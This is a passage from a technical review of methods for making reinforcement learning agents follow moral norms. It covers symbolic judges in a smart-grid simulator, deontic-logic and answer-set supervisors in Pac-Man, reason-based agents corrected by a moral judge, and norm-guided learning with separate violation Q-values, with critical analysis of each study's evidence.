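### Adding and removing judges

Chaput also tested whether agents could adapt when the judges changed. The incremental set-up started with only the affordability judge, and Chaput added the judges for sustainability, inclusiveness and security of supply at steps 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 respectively. The decremental set-up started with all four judges, and Chaput removed the same three on the same schedule. Chaput included removals because replacing an outdated value means removing one judge and adding another.

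Chaput and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the agents can comply with the judges' rules, including when the rules change. *Learning multi-value ethical behaviours by combining symbolic judging agents and learning agents* (2023) reaches the same conclusion.

The reward after a change does not establish this by itself, because the average moves even if the agents' behaviour stays the same. Suppose the judges give 1 for affordability, 1 for security of supply, 0.6 for sustainability and 0.5 for inclusiveness. The average is 0.78. Removing sustainability raises it to 0.83, and then removing inclusiveness raises it to 1, although the agents have learned nothing new. The decremental runs also end with affordability alone, one of the easiest values to score well on.

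The French paper offers better evidence because it tracks each judge's score separately over 10,000 steps. With all four judges active, the agents' sustainability scores improved, though less than when sustainability was the only value. In the incremental runs, the agents still learned sustainability and did slightly better on inclusiveness than agents that had all four judges from the start. The schools' rewards varied most, which Chaput and colleagues attribute to the schools' larger range of actions.

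Average rewards rose for most of the run but fell towards the end, largely because of inclusiveness. Chaput and colleagues could not tell whether the learning algorithm or the rules caused the decline. The seasons may also have contributed. If each step is one hour and the runs begin in January, the last 2,700 steps run from November to late February, when the buildings need the most heating.

The seasons also complicate the incremental runs. On the same assumptions, the new judges join in late March, mid-June and early September, so a change in reward could come from either the new judge or the weather. Running the daily version, which has no seasons, on the same schedule would help separate the two effects. Another useful control would be agents that stopped learning just before each change. If the agents that kept learning scored higher with the new judges than those that stopped, that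 would be direct evidence that they had adapted.

### What a high score does not measure

A more basic problem with both sets of tests with symbolic judges is that Chaput measures how well the agents behave using the same reward they learn to maximise. A judge that gave every action a reward of 1 would produce perfect scores. High scores show that the agents can learn from the judges' reward, but not that the judges reward the right behaviour.

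Chaput asked whether agents could learn from these rewards, and whether the rewards would lead to behaviour that matches the moral values. The scores measure only whether the agents learned. Agents could score almost perfectly on affordability by constantly selling energy to the national grid, so a high score does not guarantee behaviour that matches the value.

The simulator already calculates independent measures of median comfort, equality of comfort, the share of excluded agents, wasted energy, over-consumption and trade with the national grid. Chaput could have reported these for each set of judges, much as the earlier equity score measured equality directly. They would show whether sustainable agents traded less with the national grid and whether inclusive ones made comfort more equal, although they would not settle whether the behaviour was moral.

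Chaput also chose not to tune the learners' settings for the new rewards, to save computing resources. Chaput left out DDPG and MADDPG because the aim was a proof of concept rather than the best possible score. Chaput argues that if agents can learn something useful with imperfect settings, then symbolic judgments can work as rewards.

This is a reasonable defence of the untuned settings, which would normally make the results worse, but it is a less convincing reason to omit every baseline. Testing whether agents can learn from a reward does not require a competing algorithm, but it does require an estimate of what they would score without learning. A random agent would have been easy to add. Chaput calls the single-judge runs baselines, but they only show what agents do when they have one value to pursue.

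The designers wrote the rules themselves, so no outsider has checked whether the rules express the four values correctly. *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives* proposes involving users, other affected people and moral philosophers in these choices, and running field experiments to test whether people consider the agents' decisions correct.

### Asking people to compare agents with humans

One such experiment is the comparative moral Turing test, which Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000. An evaluator reads descriptions of what a human and a machine did, without knowing which is which, and decides whether one of them acted less morally. The machine passes if evaluators do not pick it as the less moral one significantly more often than the human. Chaput suggested the test for future work but did not carry it out.

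The test would avoid the circularity because the evaluators' opinions do not affect the agents' rewards. It would also reveal problems that the judges miss. An evaluator who read that a household sold energy at every hour of a winter shortage might well object, even if the affordability judge gave the household the highest possible score.

Passing would still be a modest achievement, because the machine only has to seem no less moral than the human it is compared with. The result also depends on the number of comparisons. If evaluators always choose one of the two, and judge the machine less moral in 60 out of 100 comparisons, it fails at the usual 5% significance level. If they do so in 7 out of 10, it passes, because 10 comparisons are too few to rule out chance at that rate. A fair test would therefore need enough comparisons to detect a real difference.

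It would also be awkward to use in the smart grid. An agent's action is a set of six amounts of energy, and whether the action is fair depends on the battery, the time of day and what the neighbours need. Evaluators would need a plain description of each situation and probably several days of behaviour, since the reason for storing energy at noon may only become clear in the evening. Whoever wrote those descriptions would have to choose which facts to include, and leaving out a neighbour's shortage could change the verdict.

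## Checking actions against norms before they are taken

LAJIMA and AJAR score an action after the agent has taken it, so the agent has to behave badly for a while before it learns to stop. A normative supervisor checks the possible actions before the agent acts and removes those that break a norm. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues added one to an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man (*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2021).

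Pac-Man moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells and wins by eating all 97 food pellets. It earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for winning, and loses 1 point for each step. Two ghosts, one blue and one orange, wander at random, and Pac-Man loses the game and 500 points if it runs into one. Eating either of the maze's two power pellets makes the ghosts "scared", and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The norm forbids eating ghosts, which lowers the highest possible score from 2,170 to 1,370. This norm is only a stand-in for a moral rule, but it conflicts directly with the reward.

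### How the supervisor reaches a verdict

At every step, the supervisor translates the norms and the current state of the game into defeasible deontic logic. This is a logic of obligations in which further information can overturn a conclusion. It has three kinds of rule, which the earlier traffic example illustrates:

- A strict rule holds without exception, such as "turning right counts as proceeding".
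- A defeasible rule holds unless something speaks against it, such as "do not proceed at a red light".
- A defeater blocks a defeasible rule but establishes nothing in its place. The permission to turn right when it is safe is a defeater, because it lifts the prohibition without obliging anyone to turn.

Designers can also rank conflicting rules. A theorem prover called SPINdle then works out which obligations follow. It proves an obligation only if the conditions of a supporting rule hold and every rule for the opposite conclusion fails, either because that rule's conditions don't hold or because a higher-ranked rule overrides it.

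Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, in column 2, row 5. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The supervisor records both positions, and the fact that the ghost is scared.
2. The ghost is within one cell of the square that Pac-Man would enter by moving north, so it is in range of that move.
3. The norm forbids eating ghosts, and no other rule opposes it.
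4. Moving north with a scared ghost in range counts as eating it, so the prohibition covers moving north.

Neufeld and colleagues treat any move that could reasonably lead to a violation as a violation, so they forbid this move even though it would be harmless if the ghost wandered off.

The supervisor therefore rules out moving north, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. When no ghost is scared, the supervisor rules out nothing and the agent plays as it learned to.

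### When every action breaks a norm

Sometimes no action complies. The supervisor then tests each option by assuming that the agent is obliged to take it, and checks how the rules fare under that assumption:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

It recommends the action with the highest score and breaks ties using the agent's Q-values. The idea comes from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed the principle of preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

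Neufeld and colleagues applied this in 2022 to a position from one of their games, with one scared ghost directly east of Pac-Man and another around a corner to the north-west. Moving east, moving west and standing still all break the norm. They then added a second rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, it must do so while standing still. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when the agent breaks another obligation. Moving in either direction now breaks two rules and standing still breaks one, so the supervisor recommends standing still.

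The formula has no term for how serious a rule is, so the result depends on how the designer divides up the norms. If the designer writes one rule against injuring people and two against damaging property, an action that injures someone could score higher than one that breaks a window and a fence.

Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, rebuilt the supervisor in a way that avoids this. They used answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy them. Some rules are weak constraints, which the solver may break, and each of these has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, then at the next level down, so no number of minor breaches can outweigh a major one.

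In their most complicated set of norms for Pac-Man, a level 3 norm forbids eating the blue ghost. Two level 2 norms forbid eating the orange ghost unless Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost, and require Pac-Man to stop for one move after eating either. If the two ghosts trap Pac-Man between them, it eats the orange one, because that breaks a level 2 constraint and eating the blue one would break a level 3 constraint. Over 1,000 games it ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones.

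### Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games

Neufeld and colleagues first tested their supervisor in batches of 100 games. In the 2022 tests, they trained the agent on 250 games and evaluated it on 1,000, and Hatschka and colleagues did the same. The table compares the two versions under two sets of norms, one protecting both ghosts and the other protecting only the blue ghost.

| Norm | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
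|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90.9% | 1,608 | about 870 | about 870 |
| Eat no ghosts | Deontic logic | 90.7% | 1,210 | 23 | 20 |
| Eat no ghosts | Answer sets | 91.2% | 1,217 | 13 | 18 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | Deontic logic | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0 | about 790 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | Answer sets | 90.6% | 1,366 | 1 | 788 |

Under the first norm, the original supervisor cut the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to 43. The agent won as often as before, and its score fell mainly because it could no longer collect points for eating ghosts.

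Hatschka and colleagues report that their version is faster, with an average running time of 6.7 seconds against 10.1, and that Pac-Man ate fewer forbidden ghosts under both sets of norms. The second claim is weaker than it looks. Under the norm against eating any ghosts, Pac-Man ate 31 with their version and 43 with the original, a difference that could be due to chance. For the norm protecting only the blue ghost, they compared their 1,000 games with the older batch of 100, in which Pac-Man won 94 games and ate one blue ghost. In the larger test of the original supervisor, it ate none. Because they used the older batch, they also found that their agent won less often, and suggested that it preferred losing to eating a ghost. That explanation is unnecessary because their agent won slightly more often than the one in the larger test.

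Eating few ghosts is not enough to show good behaviour. An agent that moved at random, with no supervisor, ate only 14 ghosts in 1,000 games, but it won no games.

### Why some violations remain

Neufeld and colleagues could trace the remaining violations because the supervisor saves a report of the positions and available moves whenever no action complies. Nearly all happened when Pac-Man was in a corridor between two scared ghosts. The only exception was a dead end with a ghost at the exit. Standing still does not help in either case, since a ghost can walk into Pac-Man.

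They prove that, with two ghosts, these are the only positions in which every action breaks the norm. The proof assumes that each ghost blocks only one exit. That holds in corridors one cell wide, but in an open space a ghost diagonal to Pac-Man would block two moves at once.

The blue ghost eaten in the batch of 100 games revealed a different kind of failure, in which Pac-Man eats a ghost without breaking any norm the supervisor can detect. This happens when Pac-Man and an ordinary ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same time. The game makes the ghost scared as soon as Pac-Man moves, then determines which eats the other. When the supervisor checked the move, the ghost was not yet scared, so the prohibition did not apply, and more careful reasoning about the same facts would not have helped.

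Neufeld and colleagues responded by adding a norm against entering four risky spots in the maze when a ghost is near. With this norm, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in another 100 games, but it won 87 instead of 94. In the later test of 1,000 games, it ate none even without the extra norm, probably because an agent with more training had less reason to visit the dead end, which contains no food. The extra norm may be a useful precaution, but the experiments do not show that a well-trained agent needs it.

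### Learning the norms from a moral judge

The Pac-Man agent's designers wrote its norms in advance. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that also filters its actions but starts with no rules and learns them by being corrected. The paper illustrates this with an example about a bridge.

The agent has to carry a package from the north shore of a river to the south shore. The only way across is a narrow bridge, and people wander about at random. Some fall into the water, where they drown after a while unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent steps onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in.

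The agent's moral knowledge consists of default rules, each linking a fact to an obligation. One is "if someone is on the bridge, wait", and another is "if someone is drowning, rescue them". The fact is the agent's reason for the obligation. A ranking settles which rule wins when two conflict. The method follows the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons, and at each step the agent does the following:

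1. It finds the rules whose facts hold.
2. It checks whether any next action fits all their obligations. If none does, it records that they conflict.
3. It looks for a set of rules that it can consistently act on. A rule belongs in the set if its fact holds, the rest of the set does not contradict it, and no higher-ranked rule that applies contradicts it.
4. If there are several such sets, it picks one at random.
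5. It removes every action that is not a first step towards meeting the obligations in that set, and chooses among the rest.

Suppose someone is drowning to the south, another person is standing on the bridge in between, and the agent knows both rules but has no ranking of them. To begin the rescue it must move south, which the waiting rule excludes. This leaves two possible sets, one containing only the waiting rule and the other only the rescue rule. If the agent happens to pick the first, it removes moving south from its options and stays where it is.

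A moral judge, which can be a person or a program, now tells the agent which obligation it neglected and why, in this case that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. The agent already has this rule, so it only changes the ranking, placing the rescue rule above the waiting rule it acted on. The next time this situation arises, the rescue rule defeats the waiting rule, so only one set remains and moving south is the only permitted action. If the agent had not known the rescue rule, the same correction would have added it. If it had picked the rescue by luck, the judge would have had nothing to correct, and the agent would not have learned a ranking.

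Baum and colleagues point out that giving feedback this way is natural for people. A parent correcting a child, for example, tends to say what the child should have done and why. The judge does not need to know how the agent stores its rules or to score how bad the mistake was.

But the update can go wrong even if the judge is consistent. Suppose the agent knows only the rescue rule, and it can reach a drowning person over the bridge or along the shore. It takes the bridge and pushes someone off. The judge replies that the agent should have waited because someone was on the bridge. The agent adds the waiting rule and ranks it above the rescue rule, even though it could have followed both by going along the shore.

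In the next real dilemma, the agent waits, and the judge tells it to rescue the person. The agent then ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule. The published algorithm never deletes rankings, so the agent also keeps the opposite ranking. Each rule now defeats the other, and neither binds the agent. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work, but here the inconsistency comes from the update. One repair would be to rank the judge's rule above only the rules that conflicted with it in that situation.

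### Testing the reason-based agent

The 2024 paper contains no experiments. Dargasz built and tested a prototype for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*.

The prototype treats the two obligations differently. Not pushing anyone off the bridge is a constraint that a filter can enforce one step at a time. Rescuing someone is a task the agent has to finish, and a filter that only checks whether the next action could begin a rescue may not ensure that it does. If the drowning person is equally far away by an eastern and a western route, the agent could step east, then west, then east again. Each step could begin a rescue, but the person would drown. The prototype therefore hands control to a neural network trained with Q-learning to carry out rescues, and the ranked rules determine when it does so.

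Dargasz tested the agent in simulated versions of the bridge world, including some with chance events and a larger one. A program with fixed rules served as the judge. The agent learned its rules from the judge's corrections and followed the obligations it derived from them. Dargasz also compared it with an agent trained by the weighted-reward method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, and describes the results as promising but preliminary.

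These tests show that the design works in a small world with a reliable judge. Learning from people is one of its main attractions, but how well it would work with people who make mistakes or disagree with each other remains untested.

Dargasz argues that a reward hides how moral conflicts are resolved. Whether an agent pushes one person off a bridge to save several others depends on which numbers are larger, whereas a ranking of reasons lets people see the priority and correct it. This is an advantage, but a fixed ranking ignores probabilities. If rescue ranks above waiting, the agent will push someone into the river even for a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving someone else. Dargasz acknowledges that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, and suggests that future versions could use expected outcomes to rank the reasons.

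### Filtering compared with rewards

A filter works from the first step. The Pac-Man agent had learned to hunt ghosts, and the supervisor stopped most of the hunting without further training. The designers deleted a rule to protect only the blue ghost instead of both.

It is less clear that a filter produces better compliance. In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues trained one Pac-Man policy to score points and another to avoid eating ghosts, and combined them. Their agent ate three ghosts in 100 games, or 0.03 per game, and averaged 1,268.5 points. The supervised agent ate 0.043 per game and averaged 1,210 points. Learning did at least as well in this comparison, but three ghosts are too few to show which method complies better.

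A supervised agent's compliance also depends on what it has learned. Neufeld and colleagues trained a second agent that could not tell scared ghosts from ordinary ones and so avoided them all. Supervised under the same norm, it ate 20 ghosts in 1,000 games, while the agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate 43. The hunting agent probably ate more because it kept approaching ghosts until the last permitted move and so got trapped more often.

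The supervisor could not prevent this because it checks only the next action. It allows the agent to enter a corridor while the ghosts are still a few cells away, even if they are about to close in from both ends.

The agent's Q-values don't help either, because it learned them without the supervisor. They are calculated as if the agent will be free to take its preferred action later. Neufeld and colleagues saw how much this can hurt performance when they tried to prevent violations at their source by forbidding Pac-Man to eat power pellets. It ate no ghosts but won only 13.9% of its games, although it could still win without those pellets.

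One reason is that the forbidden cells created new places where ordinary ghosts could corner Pac-Man, and it would accept defeat before it broke the norm. The other is that the agent kept wanting something the supervisor would not allow. Suppose that, with a discount factor of 0.9, moving onto a power pellet has a Q-value of 100 and taking a detour has a Q-value of 80. Standing still costs 1 point and, as far as the agent has learned, leaves the power pellet available on the next step:

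Standing still: −1 + 0.9 · 100 = 89

The supervisor removes the move onto the pellet, and the agent picks the next best option, which is to stand still. On the next step it faces the same choice and stands still again. It can stay there until the ghosts' movements change its Q-values or a ghost eats it. If the agent had learned with the filter in place, and its Q-values reflected the missing option, standing still would be worth only −1 + 0.9 · 80 = 71, and it would take the detour.

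In a second experiment, Neufeld and colleagues allowed Pac-Man to eat any ghost for the rest of a game once it had eaten one. It broke the norm in 55 of 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. They suggest that the extra points drew Pac-Man towards positions where it could not avoid a first violation. That is plausible, but it had eaten 43 ghosts under the original norm, so the rise to 55 violations may be due to chance.

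Checking every option also takes time. In the Pac-Man tests, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to derive its conclusions, and finding the lesser evil took 45.6 milliseconds. This is fast enough for a game with at most five actions per step. The smart grid has 10¹⁸ possible actions, which is too many to check. A supervisor could check the nine typical actions that a Q-SOM agent stores, but the agent adds random noise after choosing one, so the final amounts could still break a norm. The supervisor would have to check the action again after the noise is added.

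Designers can make a filter look further ahead by adding norms about dangerous places, as Neufeld and colleagues did, but they have to discover those places first and cannot always write workable rules for them. They can also compute the filter from a model of the environment before the agent starts. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning call such a filter a shield. With a model of the ghosts' movements, a shield could keep Pac-Man out of a corridor where they would later trap him.

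However, the supervisor does not need such a model. Shields usually take their rules in linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. This logic suits requirements such as "never enter this cell", but it handles exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni write in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that integrating defeasible deontic logics into learning agents effectively and efficiently is an open problem.

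The remaining option is to let the agent learn what the norms require, so that its Q-values reflect future violations. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, does this with the supervisor's verdicts. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, train agents to minimise penalties for violations.

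## Learning to count violations separately from reward

A supervisor that only filters actions cannot keep Pac-Man out of corridors where ghosts will later trap it. In norm-guided reinforcement learning, which Neufeld introduced in 2022, the agent uses the supervisor's verdicts during training to learn a second set of Q-values that predict violations. When choosing an action, it checks these values before the ones for reward.

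### A second Q-function

For each action the agent tries during training, the supervisor determines whether the norms forbid it in the current state. This takes less work than filtering, since the theorem prover only has to look for one prohibition instead of working out every permitted action. The verdict becomes a second reward:

R_V(s, a) = −1 if the norms forbid a in state s, and 0 otherwise

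The agent then runs Q-learning on both rewards at once, using the same update rule for each. Q_R predicts task reward, and Q_V predicts violations as a negative number, so −2 means the agent expects two violations.

Suppose that entering a corridor breaks no norm, but 60% of the time two scared ghosts then trap Pac-Man and it has to eat one. Without discounting, Q_V for entering approaches 0.6 · (−1) + 0.4 · 0 = −0.6, while waiting outside has a Q_V of 0. The supervisor would allow both moves, but an agent that consults Q_V stays out. It learns to do this from experience, without the model of the ghosts' movements that a shield would need.

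The 2022 version handles contrary-to-duty obligations badly. Suppose an agent ought to take action a and, if it doesn't, ought to take b rather than c. The supervisor's rules also limit the agent to one action at a time, so an obligation to take a in effect prohibits both b and c. Each receives a penalty of −1, and the agent has no reason to prefer b. In 2024, Neufeld replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a count of the violations each action commits. Action b then receives a smaller penalty than c, because c breaks both norms. In the same paper, Neufeld introduced a "normative filter", a function that replaces the theorem prover and speeds up training considerably, because the agent no longer has to run the prover at every step.

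The yes-or-no verdict also treats obeying the stronger of two conflicting norms as full compliance. A driver who speeds to get a dying child to hospital receives no penalty, which seems right. But an agent whose own earlier choices created the conflict also receives no penalty, and Neufeld leaves open how to tell the two cases apart.

### Three ways to choose an action

With two Q-functions, the agent needs a rule for combining them. Plain lexicographic selection works as follows:

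1. Start with all the actions available in the current state.
2. Keep only those with the highest Q_V.
3. Among these, keep only those with the highest Q_R.
4. If several remain, pick one at random.

Alcaraz illustrates this with a self-driving taxi in a city, with a customer waiting nearby. The taxi gets a reward of 100 for picking the customer up and loses 1 for every time step the customer waits. The speed limit is 50 kph. Taxis may normally stop on the road to collect people, but not when a parking spot is close by, as it is here.

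| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 kph | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 kph | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 kph | 80 | −1 |

Step 2 removes both stopping and driving at 70 kph. Of the two remaining speeds, 50 kph has the higher Q_R, so the taxi drives to the parking spot at 50 kph. A weighted sum would lead to the same choice only if it subtracted more than 40 points for each violation.

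Thresholded lexicographic selection, which Neufeld uses, relaxes step 2. The designer sets a threshold C, and the agent keeps every action whose Q_V is at least C. If no action reaches C, the agent keeps those with the highest Q_V, as in the plain rule. Since Q_V never exceeds 0, a threshold of 0 gives the plain rule. With a threshold of −1, all four of the taxi's actions would qualify, and the taxi would stop on the road.

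Alcaraz proposes a third rule, δ-lexicographic selection, for designers who find the plain rule too strict. The agent keeps every action whose Q_V is within a margin δ of the best one available, then maximises Q_R without any margin. The thesis gives this example:

| Action | Q_V | Q_R |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Under the plain rule, the agent picks a. With δ = 0.3, the cut-off is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, so both a and c remain, and the agent picks c because it has the higher reward.

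A fixed threshold of −0.3 would give the same result here. The two rules differ when even the best action is likely to break a norm. If every Q_V in the table were lower by 1, no action would reach the fixed threshold, and the agent would default to action a. Under the margin rule, the cutoff would also drop by 1, so the agent would still choose action c.

The margin does not depend on how much reward the agent gains by using it. If c had a reward of 10.1, the agent would still prefer it to a, accepting 0.2 expected violations for 0.1 more reward. The agent also gets a new margin at every decision. Q_V assumes that the agent will comply as well as it can from the next step on, so an agent that accepts an extra 0.2 expected violations at each of ten decisions accepts 2 in total without ever exceeding δ. A threshold below 0 has the same weakness. To limit the total, the agent would have to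 observe how many violations it has already committed.

Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin to a percentage of the gap between the best and worst Q_V. At 10%, the cut-off in the example is −0.1, which excludes c. (The thesis prints 0.1, but no action could reach a positive cut-off.) Oddly, a terrible option makes the agent less strict under this version. If b's Q_V were −10 instead of −1, the cut-off would fall to −1 and the agent would choose c, even though a and c had not changed.

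### Pac-Man with and without a supervisor

Neufeld tested norm-guided learning in the single-ghost Pac-Man game where a weighted sum had failed to prevent some violations. The game has a 5-by-3 grid, 11 food pellets and one power pellet. The highest possible score without eating the ghost is 599. The norms protect the ghost indirectly. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person.

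After training, each agent played 1,000 test games, with or without the supervisor filtering its moves. Each norm-guided row covers two agents with identical results, one using a weighted sum and the other using thresholded selection with a threshold of 0.

| Agent | Supervisor in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
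| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Most of the violations that remained under norm-guided learning came from errors in learning, not from situations with no compliant move. With the supervisor, which can only choose among the available moves, the same agents ate one ghost in 1,000 games, so Pac-Man almost always had a compliant move. An accurate violation table would have led the agent to that move without the supervisor.

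The ordinary agent complied fully under supervision but played badly, because it had trained without the norm. The norm-guided agent performed no worse under supervision. Neufeld therefore recommends using norm-guided learning to steer the agent away from situations that lead to violations, and a supervisor to catch violations the agent can still avoid.

When Neufeld added a norm that explicitly permitted eating the blue ghost and retrained the agents, their results matched the ordinary agent's exactly. This is expected if the permission cancels the prohibition, because every violation signal is then 0 and the agents maximise only the task reward.

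The full-sized maze with two ghosts has too many states for a table of Q-values, so Neufeld estimated each Q-function as a weighted sum of features, such as the number of ghosts within one step of Pac-Man. The agents trained for 300 games, and the norm-guided agent chose its moves using a weighted sum of Q_R and Q_V. The last two columns give totals for 1,000 test games.

| Agent | Supervisor in test games | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten |
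|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | 90.8% | 1,546 | 823 | 846 |
| Norm-guided | No | 91.9% | 1,228 | 19 | 15 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 2 | 41 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 0 | 21 |

Neufeld concludes that learning works better than supervision here, because the norm-guided agent avoids some of the corridors where ghosts could trap it. But it ate 34 ghosts and the supervised agent ate 43, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence for combining the two methods is better, since the combined agent ate 21, and a drop from 43 to 21 is unlikely to be chance. The supervised agents also ate almost only orange ghosts, although the norms protect both ghosts equally. This imbalance is far too large to be chance, and Neufeld does not explain it.

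The lexicographic agent is missing from this table because it never left its starting point, the only place where it had no chance of eating a ghost.

Designers also have to give the learner features for every distinction that the norms make. When Neufeld permitted Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts but not orange ones, the norm-guided agent still avoided both, because its features counted nearby ghosts regardless of colour. With a separate feature for each colour, it ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones. An ordinary agent under supervision ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones. Neufeld warns that providing all the necessary features may be impractical in complex settings.

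### A taxi that learns traffic norms

Alcaraz builds on this method in π-NoCCHIO. The agent still learns Q_R and Q_V, but argumentation graphs replace the theorem prover. Each norm has its own graph, and several stakeholders contribute arguments to it. A norm applies if its condition holds and the norm's own argument is in the grounded extension. After each step, a judge examines the state the agent has reached and returns −1 for each norm the agent has broken.

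The agent needs these verdicts only during training, so the finished taxi can run without the stakeholders' models. This keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private. After an accident, investigators can reconnect the models to find out which norms applied.

Alcaraz tested the design in a 10-by-10 grid of roads, pavements and walls. At each step, the taxi picks one of four directions and drives slowly or fast. It loses 1 point for a slow step, 0.5 for a fast one, and 10 more for hitting a wall. It earns 100 for delivering a passenger to a building. It can collect one passenger from the road or, for a further penalty of 5 points, another from a parking spot. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road, and the last two have exceptions. Each episode lasts at most 60 steps.

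| World | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | The basic version | Reward of 77 out of a possible 79 |
| Taxi-B | Time is free until the taxi has a passenger, and collecting one earns 50, or 45 at the parking spot | Reward of 140.5 out of a possible 140.5 |
| Taxi-C | With a probability of 10%, the speeding norm applies even if an exception holds | The taxi learned to comply when the exception was cancelled |
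| Taxi-D | Crossing one pavement tile gives a short cut | Under the plain rule, the taxi avoided the short cut. With δ = 1, it took it, for a higher reward and one violation |

The taxi trained for 2 million steps in the Taxi-A and Taxi-B worlds, which took about ten minutes. It fell 2 points short in Taxi-A because it perceived time only in blocks of five steps. It could not tell when morning was about to become day, so it took a step back instead of picking up its passenger.

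In Taxi-B, the average reward fell at first as violations became rarer. The taxi first found the passenger on the road, then learned that stopping there broke a norm, and needed more time to find the passenger at the parking spot. Its final policy reached the maximum reward partly by waiting for the evening, when an exception let it drive fast.

Taxi-C tests a feature that lets a human operator switch a norm on or off. The taxi observes the setting as part of its state, so it can respond to the change without further training, but only for norms it has trained on.

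These results show that the parts work together, but the tests were easy. A route without violations was available, and the worlds had little randomness apart from the random overrides in Taxi-C. Alcaraz judged each final policy from a separate run and compared only two versions of π-NoCCHIO, one with the plain rule and one with δ. A comparison with a weighted-sum agent would have shown whether the second Q-function improved compliance.

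The δ = 1 result also depends on Taxi-D having only one short cut. Since the margin resets at each decision, a second pavement tile further along could have led the taxi to commit a second violation.

### Where strict priority is fragile

Discounting is harmless for most rewards but can distort Q_V. If a task is certain to end, Alcaraz advises setting γ to 1 for violations, so that a distant but inevitable one counts in full. The reported taxi runs used 0.99, and under strict priority even this mild discount can matter. Suppose the taxi must break one norm whatever it does. Breaking it now has a Q_V of −1, and breaking it one step later has a Q_V of −0.99. Under the plain rule, that difference decides the choice, so the taxi delays the violation as long as possible, however much reward it loses.

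A stronger discount can increase the number of violations. At γ = 0.9, two violations seven steps away count as 2 · 0.9⁷ = 0.96, so the agent prefers them to one violation now. At γ = 0.99, the agent would not make this trade within 60 steps, because two violations 60 steps away still count as 1.09. In a task that never ends, though, the undiscounted number of violations could grow without limit, so the designer has to discount them.

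Small errors in the Q-values are another problem. Alcaraz points out that the plain rule may discard an action because its value is 0.998 instead of 0.999, even if the gap exists only because learning has not finished. This matters less if full compliance is possible, because in a table that starts at 0, actions that never lead to an unavoidable violation all keep a Q_V of exactly 0 and so tie.

If every action carries some risk, exact ties disappear. Two equally risky actions might have estimated Q_V values of −0.101 and −0.100, and the plain rule would pick the second even if it earned 10 points and the first earned 60. When the agent estimates its Q-values from features or with a neural network, ties are rare even among safe actions. A small δ fixes this by treating nearly equal values as ties. It might not have got Pac-Man moving in the large maze, where leaving the starting point carried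 a real risk.

Learning Q_R poses a less obvious difficulty. Neufeld writes that the agent has to learn each Q-function individually, and gives the ordinary Q-learning update. Taken literally, this means the update for Q_R uses the next action with the highest Q_R value, even if the norms forbid that action and the agent will never take it.

In an example from Neufeld, a self-driving vehicle is on a road that leads through private land, which it may not enter. A supervised vehicle drives up to the boundary and has to turn back, whereas a norm-guided one is supposed to choose a permitted route from the start. Suppose the route through the private land is worth 100, the permitted route 70, and turning back at the boundary 40. With the ordinary update, driving towards the boundary has a Q_R of 100. Its Q_V is 0, because the vehicle can still turn back. The norm-guided vehicle therefore drives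 to the boundary, turns back and ends up with 40, just like the supervised one.

The repair is to update Q_R with the action that the agent would really choose next:

Q_R(s, a) ← Q_R(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q_R(s′, a\*) − Q_R(s, a) ]

Here a\* is the action that lexicographic selection picks in s′. With this update, driving towards the boundary is worth only 40, so the vehicle takes the permitted route. The taxi's near-perfect scores suggest that either its program used a similar update or the grid contained no such trap.

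The same assumption affects the method's guarantee. Neufeld gives a short proof that lexicographic selection with a threshold of 0 yields a policy with the fewest possible violations and, among all such policies, the highest reward. Because the policy only has to minimise violations, not avoid them altogether, this result also covers dilemmas, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had to exclude. But the proof assumes correct Q-values and does not show that the agent will learn them. The standard convergence result for Q-learning applies to Q_V, but it is not enough for Q_R with the corrected update, because the choice of a\* can change whenever two nearly equal Q_V values switch order.

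### Norms that extend over time

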